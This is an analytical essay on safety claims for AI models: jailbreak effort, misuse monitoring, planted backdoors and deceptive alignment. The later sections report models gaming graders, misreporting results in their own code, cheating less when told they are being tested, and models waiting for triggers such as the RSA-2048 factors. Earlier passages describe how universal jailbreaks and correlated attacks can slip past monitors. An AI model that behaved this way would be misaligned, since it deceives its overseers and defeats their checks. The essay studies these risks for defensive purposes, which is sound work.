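This is the same gap between random and chosen steps as before. With 10,000 dimensions, all but one in a billion random disturbances move a point less than about $0.06\epsilon$ in the damaging direction. A classifier that is allowed to fail on the remaining billionth only has to withstand this small shift, whereas one that must be safe in the worst case has to withstand the full $\epsilon$.

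Worst-case training may also need more data. Robey and colleagues construct tasks for which a model needs many more examples to handle every disturbance correctly than to handle nearly all of them. They also cite tasks that a model can learn on average but not in the worst case, no matter how many examples it gets.

Their results on CIFAR-10 images show the trade-off a developer faces. The table gives the percentage of test images each method classified correctly.

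| Training method | No disturbance | At least 99% of random disturbances | Deliberate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 79.17 | 1.25 |
| Worst-case (DALE) | 84.83 | 82.90 | 50.02 |
| Relaxed | 93.82 | 88.55 | 0.71 |

The relaxed method is the best choice for a camera with a noisy sensor, but it is no better than ordinary training against an attacker. Worst-case training lowers ordinary accuracy by nearly ten percentage points here, though the drop depends on the task. On handwritten digits, a standard worst-case method correctly classified 99.16 per cent of undisturbed images and 94.45 per cent of images under attack. The relaxed method correctly classified 99.32 per cent of undisturbed images and 26.03 per cent under attack.

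### What verifiers can prove

Nobody can yet prove a worst-case claim that covers all the prompts a large language model might receive. Even for smaller networks, verification "remains an open problem", according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A typical task in this competition gives the verifier one image classifier, one image, a maximum disturbance and a time limit. The verifier must prove that no permitted disturbance changes the classifier's answer, or find one that does. The proof covers only that image and the permitted disturbances of it.

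Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) explain in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* that, for the most popular kinds of network and property, a verification method that always gives a definite answer has to solve an NP-complete problem. The best tools can prove robustness for some networks with more than a million neurons, but networks with more than a few million are still difficult to verify.

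Most of these proofs also assume exact arithmetic, whereas computers round their results. Manino and colleagues give the example of the function $x/(1+|x|)$, which should never fall as $x$ rises. In 32-bit arithmetic it gives 0.9375 at $x = 15$ but about 0.93749994 when $x$ is slightly larger. Rounding errors like this can add up across a network and invalidate a safety proof.

They tested eight software verifiers, which check the program as the computer will run it, on 912 pieces of neural-network code, with networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the verifiers gave the correct verdict for 11 per cent of the examples, the wrong one for 3 per cent and none for the rest, so roughly one in five of the verdicts given was wrong.

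*BEAVER* can handle models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters because it considers one prompt at a time. It explores the model's answers, starting with the most likely, and separately adds up the probabilities of those that pass a chosen check and those that fail. Suppose the passing answers have a total probability of 90 per cent, the failing answers have 6 per cent, and the remaining 4 per cent is unexplored. The probability of a passing answer must then lie between 90 and 94 per cent.

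This guarantee is only as reliable as the check, which might be a search for certain words or a judgement by another language model. It also covers only one of about $10^{47}$ possible ten-token prompts. To extend the result to many prompts, *BEAVER* samples them from a distribution, so the result is again an average-case claim.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) relates transformers to simpler mathematical machines that assign weights to strings, seeking more general guarantees from formal language theory. Developers could also make verification easier by training models to be checkable and choosing properties that the models satisfy by a clear margin. But if a dishonest company trained the model, a cryptographic backdoor could make the proof infeasible.

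Until such methods work, a developer can admit that the worst-case claim is unproved. Proving an average-case claim instead would not protect anyone from a person who knows a trigger.

### Bringing out a rare behaviour

Some worst-case claims may be false as well as hard to prove. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model's text as a mixture of two sources:

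$$\mathbb{P} = \alpha\,\mathbb{P}_- + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{P}_+.$$

The source $\mathbb{P}_-$ behaves badly and $\mathbb{P}_+$ behaves well. The weight $\alpha$ is the bad source's share before anyone enters a prompt. A prompt written in the style of the bad source increases that source's weight, just as evidence makes a hypothesis more likely. If each sentence multiplies the odds of the bad source by about $e^{\beta}$, then $n$ sentences multiply them by about $e^{\beta n}$, so the bad source soon outweighs the good one even when $\alpha$ is very small.

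They score behaviour from $-1$ to $+1$ and assume that the bad source's average score is at most some negative number $\gamma$ after every prompt. They then prove that some prompt of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

sentences brings the whole model's average score below $\gamma + \epsilon$.

Wolf and colleagues estimate a range of $\beta$ for Llama models, with a low end of 5. With $\beta = 5$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, six sentences are enough if $\alpha$ is one in a billion, and ten are enough if $\alpha$ is a billion times smaller. Sampling several answers and choosing the best-behaved one also helps little. With 1,000 answers, it adds $\ln(1{,}000)/5$, or about 1.4 sentences, to the length that guarantees success.

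They tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat by fine-tuning a copy to be disagreeable and prompting the original with the copy's sentences. About three sentences were enough to make the original disagreeable too, and a standard instruction to behave well delayed this by about one sentence. The copy was only a stand-in for the bad source, because nobody knows how to extract one from a real model.

The theorem is a problem for worst-case claims about prompts of unlimited length, and at least as serious a problem for average-case claims. The weight $\alpha$ is similar to a failure rate, but an attacker can offset a billionfold reduction in it by writing only four more sentences. A worst-case claim could still hold if it covered only short prompts, or if training removed the bad source completely.

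The theorem also depends on strong assumptions. The bad source must keep behaving badly after every prompt, and its sentences must remain distinguishable from the good source's however long the prompt becomes. Wolf and colleagues do not settle how well real models meet these assumptions.

### Attack spaces without clear limits

A worst-case claim needs a set $S$ of inputs, which is hard to define for a language model. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, compare this with older work on images, where an attacker might be allowed to change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Researchers who attack language models usually allow any text at all, and sometimes also let the attacker fine-tune the model.

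"Harmful" has no formal definition either. If a user asks a model to repeat a harmful sentence and it does, the output is harmful but reveals no new weakness. Researchers often use another language model to judge whether answers are harmful. Rando and colleagues point out that a defence could run the same judge internally, block every answer the judge flags and get a perfect score.

These difficulties affect average-case claims too. Both kinds of claim need a definition of the unsafe region, which requires defining harm. An average-case claim about attacks also needs a distribution over attackers' prompts, which requires deciding which prompts to include and how likely each one is.

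Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower problems with exact definitions, and developers can narrow their claims in the same way. For example, a developer could claim that no 20-token suffix makes the model comply with any of 1,000 listed requests. The claim covers about $10^{97}$ inputs, far too many to test one by one, but its meaning is definite and a single counterexample would refute it. A bounded-attacker claim could specify a budget of $300 and no access to the weights.

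### Weighing a backdoor's probability against its harm

A worst-case claim treats every unsafe input alike, even if it is very unlikely that anyone has planted a trigger. An attacker who holds a trigger needs only one unsafe input, so only its existence matters to them. The probability that someone planted a trigger matters for the separate question of whether a particular model contains one.

Suppose a company's model answers a billion prompts a year and makes a minor mistake on one in 100,000, each costing $100. There is also a 1-in-1,000 chance that someone has planted a backdoor and will use it that year, causing $10 billion of damage. These figures are illustrative.

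| Source of harm | Expected number per year | Cost of each | Expected annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor mistakes | 10,000 | $100 | $1 million |
| Backdoor | 0.001 | $10 billion | $10 million |

The backdoor probably does not exist, but it accounts for ten times as much expected harm as the minor mistakes. Halving the rate of minor mistakes would halve the measured unsafe share and reduce the expected cost by $500,000. If the company instead halved the chance of a backdoor by vetting its training data more carefully, the expected cost would fall by $5 million, though the measured share would barely change.

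The result depends on the assumed probability of a backdoor. At 1 in 10,000, the two expected costs are equal. At 1 in a million, the backdoor's expected cost is only $10,000, and the company should probably work on the minor mistakes first. A company that could not survive a $10 billion loss might still give the backdoor more weight than its expected cost suggests.

If a company thinks there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a model has a backdoor with a ten-token trigger, seeing the model pass a billion random tests should barely change that estimate. To revise it, the company needs other evidence, such as who trained the model, who could add to its training data or edit its weights, and what a search designed to find backdoors turned up.

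## Which claim fits misuse by people

Misuse happens when a person does harm by using a model for a forbidden purpose. The safety claim that best describes the risk depends on how much that person knows about the model's unsafe region.

Most people who misuse a model know nothing about its weaknesses. They ask for what they want in their own words and give up after a refusal or two. Their requests are part of ordinary traffic, so an average-case claim describes the risk well if the developer measures the failure rate on that traffic.

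Other people start without an input that makes the model fail and have to search for one. They can read about old jailbreaks, try new ones and learn from the replies. The developer can infer little about these people from the failure rate in ordinary traffic, because they soon move on to unusual prompts. The developer needs a bounded-attacker claim that states the attacker's time, skill and access.

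Someone who planted a trigger, or got it from the person who did, starts out knowing an input that makes the model fail, so a bounded-attacker claim cannot cover them. A worst-case claim over all inputs containing the trigger could cover them, but nobody can yet prove such a claim for a large language model. In practice, the developer has to ask whether anyone has planted a trigger.

A published jailbreak also gives its readers a failing input, so they don't have to search for one. But the developer can read it too and fix the weakness, whereas someone who planted a trigger has a strong reason to keep it secret.

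### Failure rates in real traffic

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) contains an average-case claim suited to ordinary users. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, the company sampled past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5 and had the new model rewrite the last reply in each. An automatic grader checked the new replies for forbidden content. OpenAI forecast that about 8.6 in 100,000 replies would break its harassment policy and that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent of replies.

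To check the method, OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 in the same way and compared the results with the rates it had seen in real use. The median error was a factor of 1.2. That is accurate enough to guide decisions about harassment, where each failure does limited harm and the total matters most. The forecast would miss people who adapt their prompts to the new model, because the sampled conversations predate it.

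### The same failure rate for two harms

Suppose a model complies with 0.1 per cent of requests for an insulting message and 0.1 per cent of requests for help with a chemical weapon. It receives a million requests for insults and 1,000 for chemical weapons help in a year. These figures and the costs below are illustrative.

The model writes about 1,000 insults. If each does $20 of harm, the total is $20,000, and the company might reasonably work on other problems instead. The model is also expected to give about one useful answer about weapons, and there is a 63 per cent chance that it gives at least one. If one such answer in 100 leads to an attack that costs $10 billion, the expected cost is $100 million. To reduce this to $20,000, the company would have to cut the failure rate for weapons to one in 5 million.

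Even this calculation treats the 1,000 requests as a fixed number, but a person who badly wants a weapon can keep asking.

How dangerous a model's failures are depends on how many answers the person misusing it needs. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, a January 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, assumes that a small team without top experts would need at least hundreds of answers to build a biological weapon. If a project needs 100 answers and each request works 0.1 per cent of the time, the team would have to send about 100,000 requests and would probably attract attention long before it finished. With a universal jailbreak that works 75 per cent of the time, it would need only about 133 requests.

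Developers therefore worry most about universal jailbreaks. OpenAI gives a similar reason for focusing on them in cybersecurity, where a serious attack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges with the model. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would need more resources and the model's work would get worse. For harms like these, a useful claim might be that a skilled person with an ordinary account and 100 hours has at most a 1 per cent chance of finding a universal jailbreak.

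The 1 per cent is the chance that a single attacker succeeds. If 100 people try independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent, so the developer also has to estimate how many people will try.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has its own experts attack new models and reports how long the attacks take to succeed. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models over six months. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) puts the improvement at roughly 40-fold, although the institute still broke every system it tested.

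According to Davies, the time a jailbreak took varied with the kind of harm, from 10 minutes for other harmful content to 5 hours for biological misuse. A single figure for a whole model could therefore be wrong by a factor of 30 for the harm that matters. Davies also found only a weak relation between a model's capability and its resistance to jailbreaks, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation. Developers have to engineer security, because it does not come automatically with greater capability.

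The figures from 2026 do not continue the steep rise. According to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*, the institute's experts needed six hours to develop a jailbreak for GPT-5.5, from April, that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request they tested. OpenAI then changed its safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the fix. In July, OpenAI disclosed that the institute had found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing, often within hours.

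These times are hard to compare because the conditions differ. With GPT-5.6, the testers could see the exact wording of the safety policy, the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and each classifier's output as they worked. An outsider would have none of this and would probably take longer. But a popular model attracts far more attackers than the institute has staff, and one of them may succeed sooner by luck.

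### Prices, patches and success rates

FAR.AI estimates jailbreak prices by counting how many known attacks succeed. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled jailbreaks from 67 known techniques and called one universal if it worked on more than 75 per cent of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. Of 1,000 random combinations, 63 were universal against Grok 4.5 and 18 against Gemini 3.1 Pro. Finding each one cost about $58 on average for Grok and $278 for Gemini. Experts who chose the combinations did much better, succeeding with 385 out of 500 against Grok and 231 out of 500 against Gemini.

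Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, so the rule of three implies that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of such random combinations are universal against them. Yet UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 shortly before. The results are compatible because Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the model's responses, UK AISI had privileged access, and OpenAI had worked to block the jailbreaks UK AISI reported. A figure for attacker effort therefore means little without a description of the attacker's methods and access.

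OpenAI also ran its own automated search for universal jailbreaks, using the equivalent of about 80 years of computing on a single A100 chip. It tested the best one on a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0 per cent of them, almost the same as the 83.6 per cent it solved without the jailbreak. With the safeguards on, it solved 10.0 per cent at first and none after OpenAI improved them.

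The zero applies only to that one attack. Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for over a month, and OpenAI addressed all their findings before launch. UK AISI still expected further testing to find similar jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues found that a defence can stop every known attack and still fail quickly against an attacker who adapts to it.

Other results are success rates for a single attempt. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from public red-teaming competitions and gives the chance that one attempt to get help with chemical weapons will succeed. In November 2026 this was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. At those rates, the chance that at least one of fifty independent attempts succeeds is 51 per cent for Astra and 95 per cent for Neon, so an attack can take little effort even when the rate per attempt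 is low.

### Holding a model back

A single jailbreak of a capable enough model can have large consequences. Kahn (2026) reports in *U.K. agency finds 'universal jailbreaks'* that within days of Anthropic releasing Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak that unlocked the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities. On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and its underlying model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both for everyone, partly because it could not check users' nationalities.

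In November 2026 Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company wants its safety and security measures to keep up with the pace of development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive Amodei (2026) argues that people's ability to misuse a model for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and how the developer tests them.

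A failure rate in ordinary traffic would give little reason for such a pause, because very few users ask for help with weapons. The decision makes more sense if it was based on how much effort an attack takes. A more capable model is more useful to an attacker, so filters that take a few hours to defeat may be adequate for one model but not for its successor.

### Managing misuse without a robust model

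Redwood Research's essay, which Ryan Greenblatt wrote with contributions from Buck Shlegeris, argues that a company can prevent catastrophic misuse even if attackers can jailbreak its models. The company has to catch a dangerous user before they have received enough help. For biology, the plan works roughly like this:

1. The company removes sensitive biology from the main model's training data and offers a separate biology model to users who need it.
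2. Those users prove their identity, for example with a passport, so that a ban is hard to evade and the police can find them.
3. Several different monitoring models check requests and answers, and human experts read the most suspicious ones.
4. If the experts find an attempt at bioterrorism, the company bans the user and reports them to the FBI. An attempted jailbreak also leads to a ban.
5. An automated system collects new jailbreaks from public forums and tests them, so that the company can quickly retrain its monitors.

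The monitors can be quite unreliable. Suppose a project needs 100 dangerous queries and the monitors catch each with a probability of only 5 per cent. The chance of catching the user before they finish is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} \approx 99.4\%.$$

Redwood Research thinks the company can tolerate more failures in cybercrime than in biology. Thousands of people already hack for a living, so a model that isn't vastly better than they are does harm mainly by making their work cheaper. The company might be able to keep the damage below $100 million just by limiting criminal queries to fewer than about 100,000, whereas in biology hundreds of queries could be too many.

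Companies already use parts of this plan. OpenAI, for example, reviews accounts that repeatedly seek dangerous help, can restrict or ban them, and reserves its most sensitive capabilities for vetted users. On deliberately difficult test conversations, its monitoring system caught 94.8 per cent of dangerous biology cases and 80.6 per cent of dangerous cybersecurity cases. Those rates are far above 5 per cent, but a skilled attacker would try to write queries that the monitors miss.

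### Objections to the plan

The 99.4 per cent figure assumes that the monitors' chance of catching each query is independent of the others. Suppose instead that one attacker in 20 uses a method the monitors always catch, while the other 19 use methods they never catch. The average detection rate per query is still 5 per cent, but 95 per cent of attackers finish their projects. A universal jailbreak that also evades the monitors would produce this pattern.

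Redwood Research hopes that attackers will find it hard to develop such a jailbreak, because they would have to fool several models and would risk a ban with every practice attempt. The automated attack by Davies and colleagues set off many flags, which gives this hope some support. But an attacker who got the finished jailbreak from someone else would avoid most of the risk.

The plan also works much less well if a few answers are enough to do harm. With the same 5 per cent chance of detecting each query, the company catches someone who needs 30 queries 79 per cent of the time, but someone who needs 10 only 40 per cent of the time. Redwood Research doubts that so few answers would help much with biological weapons, but acknowledges that the conclusion may depend on this.

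The risk also grows with the number of attackers. If 200 people each have a 0.6 per cent chance of finishing 100 queries undetected, the chance that at least one does is about 70 per cent. Redwood Research suggests that the company shut down the biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted weapon-building with its models are open at once. That would limit the damage from many attackers, provided the monitors caught some of them early.

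Rapid patching also has limits. Kahn reports that Stanislav Fort, a founder of the security company AISLE, told Fortune that fixing the jailbreaks UK AISI found in GPT-5.6 blocks those attacks but not the wider category. A company also has to hear about a jailbreak and decide to act. Gleave, in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, describes developers who listen to outside researchers but dispute how serious a finding is, set their own timetable and do not promise a fix.

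The most serious gap is models whose weights anyone can download. Users can run these models on their own computers, where the developer can't ban their accounts or read their queries. *Security Stress Test* adds that the developer can't patch copies people already have, so a published bypass keeps working on them indefinitely. Davies reports that open-weight models were 15 times easier to compromise than closed ones. Redwood Research limits its plan to models that a company serves to customers. When a commenter on *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* raised cheaper and more capable open models, the author replied that he hoped to prevent the release of dangerous ones.

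Attackers can also choose between companies. Timm and colleagues warn that someone refused by one model could look for another that will help. If four models are equally useful to an attacker and cost $58, $278, $5,000 and $50,000 to jailbreak, the attacker pays $58. Doubling the cost of jailbreaking the most secure model would make no difference to them, so a company's figure for the effort needed to jailbreak its own model may greatly overstate how much protection the public gets.

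The plan is therefore most convincing for a closed model, a harm that takes many queries, and an attacker with no equally capable alternative.

### Evidence about a planted trigger

Planting a well-hidden trigger would not change any of these effort figures. If UK AISI tested a clean copy of a model and a copy with the signature backdoor, its experts would find the same ordinary jailbreaks in both after about the same number of hours, even though the person with the signing key could trigger the backdoor without searching.

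Account checks and monitoring can still help against someone who uses a planted trigger, because the trigger does not necessarily make the harmful answer look harmless. A separately trained monitor that reads the answers might catch someone using a trigger to get help with a weapon, just as it might catch someone using a jailbreak. It offers less protection if the backdoor produces something subtle, such as a security flaw in a long program. Monitors that read the model's internal activity are also less dependable here, because whoever altered the model may have altered that activity too.

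Evidence about whether a trigger exists must come mostly from how the company made the model. Suppose, for illustration, that the company puts the chance of a planted backdoor at 10 in 10,000: 5 from poisoned text on the public web, 3 from an employee who altered the training data or code, and 2 from someone who replaced the weights after training. The company needs different evidence for each route.

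Replaced weights are the easiest to check for. When training ends, the company can compute a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights and store it where nobody can change it. If the model in service has the same fingerprint, nobody has altered its weights since then, and the estimate falls from 10 in 10,000 to about 8.

Access records are relevant to the risk from employees. A log that nobody can edit would show who changed the data, code or weights, and the company could require a second person to approve each change. OpenAI protects its weights with measures including access controls, monitoring and a programme against insider threats, which it says are meant to prevent the theft of weights and customer data. Some of these controls would also make tampering harder, but controls on data leaving the company would not, because a saboteur doesn't need to take anything out. Anthropic is also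 working on the security of its weights, and Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that this is one reason it postponed training its next model.

Reproducible training lets an outsider check that the recorded data and code really produced the weights. The company saves the model at regular intervals, and the checker reruns the training for some of those intervals. A checker who reruns 50 of 1,000 intervals at random has a 5 per cent chance of finding tampering confined to one interval, and about a 96 per cent chance if it affected 60. Reruns may not match exactly, because computers can round the same calculation differently, so the checker has to accept small differences, and an attacker might hide a change within them. The random numbers used in training must also come from a source the trainer cannot control, since Goldwasser and colleagues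 showed that tampering with those alone can plant a backdoor.

A perfect rerun of training would still reproduce a backdoor that came from poisoned data. To address this, the company needs to know where each training document came from, when it was collected and who could have changed it. OpenAI, like other developers, trains its models partly on publicly available text from the internet, and a few hundred poisoned documents can be enough to plant a simple trigger. The company cannot tell from provenance records whether a stranger's web page is harmless, but it can identify documents from sources that anyone could edit, then leave them out or examine them more closely. If someone later discovers a trigger, the records can also help trace who planted it and which other models were trained on the same text.

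## Which claim fits a misaligned model

A misaligned model can do harm without anyone attacking it or planting a trigger. If it can tell that open misbehaviour would lead to retraining, its own aims give it a reason to behave well while it is being watched and wait. It could then misbehave at any sign that the situation is real and the opportunity is good, such as a working password or a gap in the monitoring. The Alignment Research Center calls such a model deceptively aligned.

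A misaligned model can misbehave during ordinary use, so banning suspicious users or making jailbreaks harder does not help. Records that can show whether anyone tampered with a model do not help either, because a fingerprint of the weights would only confirm that the company had deployed the same misaligned model it trained.

### Three patterns of failure

The claim a developer needs depends on when the misaligned model misbehaves. It might do so at a steady low rate, whenever it detects a certain condition, or only after one particular event.

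A steady low rate could get past testing even if the model cannot tell tests from real use, because a model usually spends far longer in use than in training. Suppose it takes a catastrophic action with probability $10^{-7}$ each time it acts. The chance that 100,000 tests show at least one such action is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{100{,}000} \approx 1\%,$$

while a billion actions in use would include about 100.

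An average-case claim is sound for this pattern because tests and real use have the same failure rate. But showing that the rate is below one in a billion is difficult, because by the rule of three it takes 3 billion tests without a failure.

A model that chose its rate carefully would be even harder to catch. If it acted about nine times in a billion uses, it would still pass all 100,000 tests 99.9 per cent of the time. Even if the developer ran as many tests as there were real uses, the model could pick a rate that gave it a one-in-four chance of passing every test and then acting at least once in real use.

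If the model misbehaves whenever it recognises a real opportunity, the unsafe region need not be small. A model that misbehaves on 1 per cent of real tasks, but never on anything it takes for a test, has an unsafe share of 1 per cent in use and close to zero in testing. An average-case claim about real use would describe the risk correctly, but the developer can measure that share directly only by deploying the model. Replaying recorded conversations, as OpenAI did to forecast failure rates, narrows the gap between testing and real use. This is harder when the model uses tools, because someone has to simulate the tools' responses.

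A model that waits for a single event behaves well in tests, and in use until the event happens. Years of good behavior would be little evidence of what it will do after the event.

### Mistaking a test for reality

The Alignment Research Center argues that a deceptive model waiting for a real opportunity to act could expose itself by mistake. However good it is at spotting tests, it probably has some small chance of mistaking one for a real opportunity and acting. A benign model has no plan to act on, and catastrophic actions are complicated, so it is extremely unlikely to carry one out by accident.

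Suppose the probability of a catastrophic action on a test input is $10^{-12}$ for a deceptive model and $10^{-30}$ for a benign one. A million tests would almost certainly find no failure in either. But even if estimates of these probabilities were off by a factor of a million, the estimate would be at least $10^{-18}$ for the deceptive model and at most $10^{-24}$ for the benign one, so the developer could still tell them apart.

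The deceptive model can make its mistakes rarer by demanding more certainty before it acts. Let $c$ be the confidence it requires that a situation is real, and suppose its confidence is well calibrated, so that it is right at least a share $c$ of the times it acts. If it meets tests and real situations equally often, then

$$\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{test}] \leq \frac{1-c}{c}\,\Pr[\text{acts} \mid \text{real}].$$

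A model that requires 99.9 per cent confidence and acts in 1 per cent of real situations would act in at most about one test in 100,000. At 99.9999 per cent, the limit is one in 100 million. As the required confidence rises, the rate soon becomes too small to measure by sampling.

The argument also needs a way to recognise a catastrophic action. The centre's default plan is to have a weaker, trusted model examine each action the stronger model proposes. The weaker model would have more time and could question the stronger one and run experiments. It would flag anything it did not understand.

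This detector can be unreliable and still be useful. If it catches one catastrophic action in 1,000, the deceptive model's measured rate falls from $10^{-12}$ to $10^{-15}$, still far above the benign model's. But if it can never catch certain actions, and the stronger model can identify them, the measured rate may be no higher than a benign model's. False alarms can also hide the difference between the two models. If the detector wrongly flags a harmless action on one in a billion inputs, both models will measure about $10^{-9}$.

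### An event that testers cannot produce

RSA-2048 is a published 617-digit number, the product of two large primes that nobody has made public. Anyone who had the primes could confirm them by multiplying. The Alignment Research Center describes a model that behaves well until it encounters these primes, then acts catastrophically.

The argument from occasional mistakes does not work here, because the model can check the factors. Forged news might convince a model that a certain year had come, but false factors would fail the check. A random guess at a correct factor would succeed with probability below $10^{-300}$.

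The holder of a planted signing key can use it from the first day. If the trigger is instead the factors of RSA-2048, perhaps neither the developer nor an attacker has them when the company releases the model. A bounded-attacker claim could then be true on release and become false once somebody publishes the factors, which many copies of the model might read on the same day.

A tester who has the weights could try to bypass the check by altering the model's internal activity to imitate the effect of the factors appearing. This works only if the tester finds the right part of the model or an automatic search happens to reach it. An alteration that is too strong can also make a harmless model misbehave. For example, a benign model may be able to predict what a hostile system would do, and the tester might turn that ability into hostile behaviour.

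RSA-2048 is an extreme case, but the same difficulty could arise without cryptography. The centre suggests that a model might wait for a social development that it expects but its testers do not.

### Backdoors as an analogy for deception

Christiano and colleagues studied backdoors partly as a model of deceptive alignment. When their game between attacker and defender is applied to deception, the honest function $f$ is a fully cooperative model and the backdoored function $f^*$ is a deceptive one. The input distribution $\mathcal{D}$ is the training distribution, and the trigger $x^*$ is an input on which the deceptive model stops cooperating.

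Much of the comparison holds. The two models must agree on nearly all training inputs, since training would otherwise tend to correct the deceptive one. The developer can also watch each input as it arrives, as the defender does in the game. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation, but trained networks are hard to interpret even without it.

The analogy breaks down because the defendability theorem assumes a randomly chosen trigger, whereas a deceptive model's trigger depends on its own reasoning about whether it is in training. The winning defence also relies on training new models on the suspect model's answers. If ordinary learning made the suspect model deceptive, it could make the new models deceptive too. They might then agree with the suspect model on the inputs where the defender needs them to differ.

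Christiano and colleagues therefore see more promise in mechanistic defences, such as their check on decision trees. For a language model, such a defence might detect the computation the model uses to infer that it is in training, but they have few examples of these defences so far.

Unlike someone facing a planted backdoor, the developer has no hostile trainer withholding information. The developer has the training data and can record every step of training. Christiano and colleagues describe an obfuscated backdoor whose trigger a defender could easily find with the original secret key. They suggest that the record of training might similarly help with deception.

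The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* also includes watching the training process in its plan, and explains why the centre is willing to sample some things but not others. A developer can safely estimate from samples how often people ask for homework help, because nothing has shaped people's habits to mislead the developer. But training has shaped the model's parameters to make its behaviour look good, so good behaviour on a sample of inputs is weaker evidence about its behaviour on other inputs.

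The plan is far from complete. One optional part would detect outputs that look good for the wrong reasons, which would help against both deception and cheating, but according to the post, nobody has yet stated this idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

### Misalignment that nobody planted

An obvious objection to using backdoored models as evidence is that researchers trained them to misbehave. *Sleeper Agents* showed that conditional misbehaviour can survive safety training, but not that ordinary training produces it. In *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, thezvi expects larger models to confine such behaviour more narrowly, but this prediction is also about behaviour that already exists.

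There is now some evidence that milder forms arise on their own. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments in which models learned to exploit flaws in their training, almost always without being led to do so. One exploit was to comply only in certain contexts. Models came across it by chance, were rewarded and then used it more.

A released model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, gives a more direct example. In November 2026, peralice tested it on a coding task built to tempt models into cheating (*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*). The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 per cent of runs. The rate fell to 7 per cent when the prompt began with a sentence saying the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same sentence reduced cheating only from 57 to 53 per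 cent.

In effect, the trigger for Fable 5.2's cheating was the absence of a sentence. A developer who always included that sentence would measure about a fifth as much cheating as occurred without it.

Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10 per cent of runs on a wider set of such tasks, compared with about 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. peralice first suspected that the automatic graders were flagging honest work by mistake, but then found that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code. It also cheated on an ordinary benchmark task with exploitable flaws. peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does.

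These results came from a couple of days' work, and the comparison with and without the sentence used a single environment. The model may have taken the added sentence as a hint that cheating was unwelcome, without changing its view of whether it was in a test. Taking a shortcut in a coding task is also very different from waiting for a chance to cause a catastrophe. The experiment is reasonable evidence that a model's misbehaviour can depend on context even when nobody is known to have planted a trigger, but weak evidence of hidden long-term aims.

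Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) distinguishes misalignment that shows only in some contexts from pervasive misalignment, which affects a model's behaviour everywhere. Anthropic considers severe, undetected pervasive misalignment very unlikely. For the context-dependent kind, it claims only that the expected harm is low, and it lists as a limitation that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

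### Models that recognise tests

A model can behave differently when tested only if it can recognise tests, and recent models often can. Before Anthropic releases a new model, an automated auditor runs it through many scenarios. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity then reviews the transcripts, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the model's awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means this awareness appears to have shaped a real choice.

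cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, compares the results for four models.

| Model | Transcripts in which test awareness shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. Without one, a reader can't tell how far to discount the other safety results.

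As a rough calculation, suppose an audit finds misbehaviour in 1 per cent of all transcripts, and the model's awareness of being tested suppressed it completely in 43 per cent of all transcripts. The rate in the other 57 per cent is then $1/0.57$, or about 1.75 per cent. If those transcripts resemble real use, the audit has understated the rate by less than half.

The error could be far larger if the model recognises the most important tests most easily. A scenario that offers a chance to escape or seize power may look more artificial than a request to fix some code. If the model spots every such scenario, the remaining 57 per cent contain no evidence about what it would do given a real chance to do either.

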